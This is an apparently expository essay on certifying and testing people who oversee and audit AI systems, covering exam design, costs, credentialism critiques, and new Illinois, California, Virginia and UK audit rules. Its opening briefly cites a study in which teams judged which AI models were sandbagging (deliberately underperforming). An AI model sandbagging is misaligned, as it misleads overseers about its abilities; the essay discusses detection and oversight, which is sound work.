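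Taylor and colleagues used a different rule. Their team won only if it gave every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, which a 90% threshold encourages. Under the formula above, the team would have averaged about −1.5 points per model in the first phase and −0.8 in the second, both well below the score for answering 50% every time.

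Candidates may also name one fault in each case and cite their evidence. A correct diagnosis earns two more points if another reviewer could confirm it from that evidence, and a partial one earns one point. Taylor and colleagues similarly required evidence that their referee found clear. The limit is one fault because someone who lists ten possibilities may include the right one without understanding the case, and because at work each wrong suggestion takes up a colleague's time.

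If scores on any two cases had a correlation of 0.2, the exam would have a reliability of 0.80, but only a pilot could show whether 45-minute cases reach that correlation. The pilot would also have to find cases of suitable difficulty, because a case that almost nobody can solve can't separate good candidates from poor ones. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did badly with 90 minutes each, so the exam would need smaller cases than theirs. An exam body could test its cases on AI agents first and then on experienced overseers. Anthropic has used agents as repeatable stand-ins for human auditors, although it warns that they sometimes fail in ways that people don't.

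Cost would limit how many people could take such an exam. Suppose that preparing and checking each case takes 80 hours of expert time at USD 100 an hour. The 16 cases would cost USD 128,000, or USD 640 per candidate if 200 people took the exam before the exam body replaced the cases. If two markers each spent ten minutes per case at the same rate, marking would add about USD 530 per candidate. The total would be nearly USD 1,200, excluding computing and supervision. With 2,000 candidates, it would fall to about USD 600, but more people would have seen the cases and could pass them on.

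The practical exam could follow a multiple-choice one, so that fewer people would need to take the expensive part. Kane prefers a single total to separate pass marks, and suggested in The Bar Examiner in 2009 that multiple choice should have 50% to 60% of the weight in a bar exam. For AI oversight, a single total would let candidates make up for missed faults with good answers on law. Reporting the two scores separately would avoid this, and an employer could decide which mattered more for the job.

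### Checklists and tests in the workplace

An exam of this kind would still test people on unfamiliar systems, away from their colleagues and normal workload. An organisation that has to show its oversight works also needs to know what happens with its own system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking this under Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

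One approach is a checklist, with which an auditor might confirm that the overseer has received adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, and a certification such as the AIGP can easily serve as evidence of training. But a checklist only shows whether the organisation took certain steps, which may not work. The physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI would have satisfied the training item, but they still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

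The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, override them correctly and intervene when necessary. Langer and colleagues point out that this requires people trained to run such studies, and that the results may not apply in another setting. It's also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a software update or a new member of staff could change the outcome. Small businesses may be unable to afford the testing.

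Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist may give a clear result that is wrong, with every box ticked and nobody catching any errors. It would be safer to decide whether to test people based on how much harm a missed fault could do. A company that uses AI to sort office supplies could stop at the checklist, while a hospital should test its radiologists even if it passes the checklist.

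The hospital could do this fairly cheaply with the scan-reading tool. It could mix 40 old scans, each with a confirmed bleed that the tool had missed, into the radiologists' ordinary work over several months, much as airports insert fake threats into X-ray images. A separate record would identify the old scans, so that nobody acted on them as if they belonged to current patients. A radiologist who catches 80% of such bleeds in the long run would usually catch between 27 and 37 of the 40.

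This would test oversight under real conditions, with tired staff and mostly normal scans. A poor result could come from the radiologist, the tool's display or the number of scans the hospital expects radiologists to read per hour, so the hospital would have to investigate before blaming anyone. A good result would also depend partly on the hospital, so a radiologist who moved to another one, with a different tool and a heavier workload, would need to take the test again there.

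## The case that credentials mislead, and the replies

Better exams would answer only some of the objections to professional credentials. Critics call it credentialism when people rely on certificates beyond what they show about ability. Some think a certificate mainly reveals what its holder was already like, or that it protects people in the occupation from competition. Others think exams test the wrong abilities, or that organisations collect certificates for appearances. Most of the evidence comes from older occupations, and some of it applies to AI oversight better than the rest.

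### Certificates as signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a qualification can be valuable to its holder even if studying for it teaches nothing useful. He assumed that employers can't see how capable an applicant is, and that capable workers find the qualification cheaper or easier to get than less capable workers do. If the extra pay makes the qualification worth getting for capable workers but not for the others, only capable workers will get it, and employers will be right to pay more for it.

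In Spence's example, good workers produce 2 units and poor workers 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker ½. Poor workers are better off without the education if 2 − y* < 1, and good workers are better off with it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2. Employers can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, although education has made nobody more productive.

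Suppose that good overseers need 30 hours of study to pass an AI governance exam and others need 60, and that the certification brings a pay rise worth 45 hours of work. Only the good overseers will study for it. But if the certification becomes popular and the rise grows to 70 hours' worth, everyone will study for it, and a pass will no longer distinguish good overseers from the rest. Success can therefore make a certification less informative, unless the exam body makes the exam harder.

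The economist Bryan Caplan estimates in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that signalling accounts for about 80% of what education adds to people's pay. Many economists think the share is much lower. Part of Caplan's evidence is that the final year of a degree, which brings the diploma, raises pay far more than the earlier years do, although students presumably don't learn far more in it. He thinks a degree shows employers that someone is intelligent, conscientious and willing to conform. Willingness to conform is a drawback in an overseer, who may have to object when everyone else wants to launch a product. But a short exam probably reveals less about character than a four-year degree does, since many people can study diligently for 30 hours.

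The usual reply is that an exam that identifies better applicants helps an employer, such as a hospital choosing between two people, whether or not studying for it taught them anything. The assumption that studying has no effect is also doubtful, because investment advisers who prepared for an exam with more ethics questions later committed less misconduct.

This reply works only if good overseers find the exam easier, and the investigator who never had to learn the EU AI Act would not find it easier. A certification can also duplicate what an employer already knows, as bar exam results seemed to do in the Connecticut study of lawyers.

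Pay surveys can't show whether a certification sorts people or teaches them, because holders would earn more in either case. IAPP sells the AIGP and also publishes surveys of pay in its field, so it has an interest in finding that certified people earn more. Even an honest comparison can mislead. Suppose that large companies pay everyone USD 120,000 and small ones pay everyone USD 100,000, certified or not. If 60% of certified people and 30% of uncertified people work for large companies, certified people will earn USD 112,000 on average and uncertified people USD 106,000. A survey would find a premium of nearly 6%, even though the certification had raised nobody's pay. Following the same people before and after they passed would be more informative, but it would still measure what employers pay for, not how well anyone oversees AI.

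### Credentials as barriers

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman distinguished registration, certification and licensing as three ways to regulate an occupation. Under registration, practitioners must put their names on an official list, but the authorities can't turn anyone away.

In his case against licensing, Friedman argued that practitioners tend to gain control of the licensing board because they care more about the rules of their occupation than their customers do. They also benefit from having fewer competitors, so they are likely to demand more of newcomers than safety requires, which raises prices and shuts out people who could do good work. Friedman thought certification could achieve almost everything people wanted from licensing, so his argument is partly a defence of voluntary credentials.

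The sociologist Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that American employers' educational requirements had risen faster than the skills their jobs needed, and that educated groups used these requirements to keep good jobs for themselves. This can happen without a legal requirement if enough employers ask for the same credential.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) studied occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes work that every state licenses, such as surgery. They estimate that licensing raises wages, reduces employment and lowers an occupation's surplus, the value that workers and customers get from it beyond what it costs them, by about 12%. Workers bear about 70% of the loss. Customers lose less because they value licensed work more, which offsets about 80% of the rise in prices.

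Members of a licensing board gain from having fewer competitors, but IAPP gains from having more candidates because it earns money from exams, retakes, courses and fees. If 10,000 AIGP holders each paid the USD 250 maintenance fee every two years, IAPP would receive USD 1.25 million a year from that fee. It is therefore more likely to certify too many people than too few. IAPP has some reason to maintain the standard, since employers would eventually stop valuing a certification that anyone could get, but it would receive the extra income before its reputation suffered.

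ISACA's entry rule for the AAIA comes closer to what Friedman feared. The rule may make a pass more valuable, but it excludes people who have no audit or accounting credential, even if they have spent years investigating AI agents.

People can work without either certification, which is the best defence against the charge that the certifications exclude people. That defence weakens as employers and governments start to require them. A job advertisement that lists the AIGP as an advantage excludes nobody, but an employer whose software rejects every application without it has created something like a private licence.

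British employers seem to be some way from that point. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers firms that check AI systems for other organisations, including AI auditors. Research conducted for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that these firms rely on training auditors in-house, because relevant courses are expensive and few have practical value. The firms also struggle to find people with the full range of skills. Excluding able people would be especially harmful in a field with so few of them.

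### What new laws ask of AI auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. From January 2028, the law will require annual audits of companies with annual revenue above USD 500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

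The Illinois law on auditing AI developers doesn't require auditors to pass an exam. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, complain that the law names "no license, certification, registry or board". They think accounting firms still have to add expertise in advanced models to their audit methods, while specialist AI evaluators know the models but test them instead of checking legal compliance. Their company could benefit from the new profession they call for. They also overstate the law when they say it forbids auditors from having research relationships with the companies they examine. Latham & Watkins says it forbids financial interests, which a research relationship need not involve.

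Latham & Watkins likewise expects few candidates to qualify at first. That shortage could make certificates more important than the legislators intended. A developer that has to defend its choice of auditor to the state's attorney general may find it easier to list the auditor's certificates than to produce evidence of good audits.

California followed in September with two laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

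This is registration in Friedman's sense. An auditor must disclose any relevant certifications and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, but it doesn't have to pass any test. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The people on each audit must "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills the audit requires, which suits work that no single person can do.

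The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its standards of independence and competence. Those rules also require competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about AI shouldn't accept the work. But an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can read an AI agent's transcripts, and the law has no similar provision for people who have spent their careers studying AI systems.

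The other Californian law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors, called independent verification organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), called them "effectively super-auditors". The version it analysed would have judged them by whether they could assess a working system's safety, identify foreseeable risks and decide whether the system needed continued monitoring. Legislators later changed the bill, and a state agency will now convene working groups to develop the standards, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Planting faults in a system for applicants to find would directly test the abilities listed in the earlier version, though counting applicants' certified staff would cost less.

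The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. It objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

Virginia may go further than either state. Its General Assembly asked a commission to study independent verification organisations and, if it favoured a framework for them, to examine whether licensing was feasible. The report is due by 1 November 2026. The licence would apply to organisations, but the licensing agency would have to decide what their staff needed to know, and it would be convenient to adopt an existing exam as the standard.

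| State | Nearest of Friedman's categories | Who first judges whether an auditor is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | None | The developer that hires the auditor |
| California, ordinary AI auditors | Registration | The auditor itself |
| Virginia, if it adopts licensing | Licensing | A state agency |

For now, the AIGP and AAIA are not barriers to auditing AI in these states. Anyone who wants to know whether that is changing should watch the detailed regulations and government purchasing rules, where a requirement can appear without much public debate.

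### Testing the wrong abilities

The psychologist David McClelland's *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973) is a famous attack on aptitude tests. He argued that such tests predict school grades because they resemble schoolwork, and that grades are a poor guide to how people do in their jobs. When people with high scores do get better jobs, he thought, the reason may be that well-off families give their children both the skills to pass tests and the connections to get hired. He concluded that employers should test a sample of the job itself, as a driving test does by having the person drive. An employer selecting police officers, for example, should follow good ones around, list what they do, and test applicants on that.

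By this reasoning, passing the AIGP exam mostly predicts passing other exams. An employer should instead follow a good investigator of AI agents for a week, note how much time the investigator spends looking for missing records, and then test applicants with an incomplete set of records.

Barrett and Depinet (1991) answered McClelland in *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence*. By then, the combined results of hundreds of studies showed that grades and aptitude tests did predict performance at work. Barrett and Depinet also found little evidence that the competence tests McClelland favoured predicted it better.

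Later research has changed the size of these effects more than the conclusion. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had adjusted their figures upward too much. They estimated correlations with job performance of 0.31 for general ability tests, 0.33 for samples of the work, and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. The AIGP is a test of job knowledge, so these figures are encouraging for IAPP. With a correlation of 0.40, someone in the top half on the exam would have about a 63% chance of being in the top half on performance.

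However, the figures may be too high for AI oversight. They come mostly from established jobs, where researchers know what a worker needs to know, and the tests often covered a single job, whereas the AIGP covers many. Most of the studies also measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which will make a knowledge test look more predictive than it is if supervisors favour people who talk knowledgeably about the work.

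McClelland was therefore wrong to dismiss written tests in general. His advice to study the job and test samples of it is still sensible where finding a fault matters more than explaining one. But his example of a driving test makes this look easier than it would be for AI oversight, because a driving examiner can see most of what matters in under an hour, while a test of AI oversight needs many cases.

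### Certificates as ceremony

A competent overseer can still make no difference. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how this happens. Organisations depend on the approval of outsiders such as regulators, customers and investors. Because outsiders find it hard to judge the work itself, they look for signs of a well-run organisation, such as the right departments, job titles and procedures. An organisation can therefore gain from adopting these structures even if they don't improve its work. When the structures get in the way, managers keep them separate from how the work is done and discourage close inspection.

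Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often make the problem worse. Examining all of an organisation's work is expensive and difficult, so auditors examine its systems for controlling the work instead. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The auditor's report then reassures the public, although nobody has checked whether the work is any good.

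The new audit laws run this risk. California's register covers audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems", and Illinois requires a detailed assessment of each developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins suggest that developers could prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving a board committee responsibility for catastrophic risks and documenting how staff should escalate incidents. These steps are reasonable, and a company that had taken none of them would be worrying. But a company can take them all, and employ certified staff as well, and still release a model that it hasn't tested properly.

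Both laws contain some protection against this. Illinois gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. California's auditors must report whether a company followed its safety protocols, and must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or in their access to systems. These rules will help only if auditors use them, which takes skill and some willingness to displease a client.

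The tools that organisations buy to govern AI can also be for show. A World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. An organisation with such a tool may still look better governed than one without it.

Defenders of certification reply that even a modest exam gives people a shared vocabulary and a minimum level of knowledge. At the hospital with the scan-reading tool, a compliance officer may never have heard of data drift before studying for the AIGP. After passing, the officer can understand an engineer who mentions it and discuss whether the tool is still safe to use. Someone the hospital hired for show may also start asking real questions, and a job title makes colleagues slightly more likely to answer them.

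These benefits are real but small, and a harder exam wouldn't stop oversight from being a formality, because an organisation can ignore its overseers however competent they are. An outsider would learn more by asking what happened the last time an overseer objected to a launch. If nobody can remember an objection, either the systems have been unusually good or the overseers have had little influence.

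### Certification as one part of a larger scheme

The UK government wants professional certification eventually but thinks the field is not ready. In its roadmap, it compares certifying or registering individuals, certifying the methods that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. It considers individual certification or registration the most promising in the near term, but says immediately setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard "may be premature". It planned to convene a consortium that would spend its first year on a code of ethics and a skills framework, and would map the information that assurance providers need. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with AI auditors.

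The UK government says that the quality of the certificates already on sale is hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues any of them. It lists IAPP's AI governance certificate among schemes that may provide some of the skills an auditor needs, but sees no clear route into AI auditing. The research with the Turing Institute found that governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems, so a single exam for both would probably serve one group badly.

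The government objects to certifying methods partly because certification could suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist. The same objection applies to professional exams, which suggest such a consensus when they mark one answer as correct. The government also considers auditing more mature than other kinds of AI assurance, but Davis and colleagues found that even the research on auditing is unsettled.

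The government's aims also conflict. It wants to improve the quality of assurance, but it also wants to increase confidence in AI and help the assurance industry grow from about £1 billion a year to as much as £18.8 billion by 2035. A weak certification could support confidence and growth for several years without improving the quality of assurance. Professional bodies have interests here too. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, has called for registration of AI assurance professionals and says that its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap.

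*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme for auditors of the most capable AI systems. Auditors would first earn an accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity, biosecurity and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Someone without accreditation could still work on audits in a limited role, such as technical analyst. The proposal has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, though most of them do not necessarily endorse every part of it.

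The limited roles answer the charge of exclusion well. An investigator who knows little law could analyse transcripts under an accredited auditor's supervision and gain accreditation later. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills. But the person who finds a fault also needs a way to get it into the report. If only accredited auditors can decide what the report includes, an auditor with little technical skill could overrule the team's most skilled investigator.

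Brundage and colleagues don't prescribe how to test candidates. Multiple-choice questions would suit much of the bottom level, which is mainly shared knowledge. An endorsement in alignment is meant to certify more, so candidates should have to find faults in actual systems or records.

Accrediting organisations is riskier. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing accreditation on an organisation's certified staff and quality management systems, which Meyer and Rowan, and Power, would expect it to collect for show. The same proposal contains a remedy, an independent body that would inspect auditors' work, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The new body would set standards, publish market analysis, fine auditors for serious violations and revoke their accreditation. To limit industry influence, its board would have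 significant representation from outside AI and auditing.

Inspections would go beyond California's plan, under which the state may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct. A careless audit can pass unnoticed if nobody complains, and the audited company has little reason to complain about an auditor who missed its faults. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct, but that doesn't help when the whole team missed the same fault.

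Brundage and colleagues suggest that inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Suppose inspectors repeat three of a firm's audits each year and catch every serious fault the firm missed. A poor firm that misses a serious fault in 20% of its audits would have about an 87% chance of being caught at least once in three years. A better firm that misses one in 10% of its audits would still have about a 61% chance. Inspectors therefore couldn't remove accreditation for a single miss without punishing many of the better firms. They would need to consider how serious the fault was and whether a competent auditor should have found it.

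Repeating audits would be expensive, and developers may resist showing their secrets to a second team. But inspectors could also compare the results with the auditors' exam scores to learn which parts of an exam don't predict how well someone audits.
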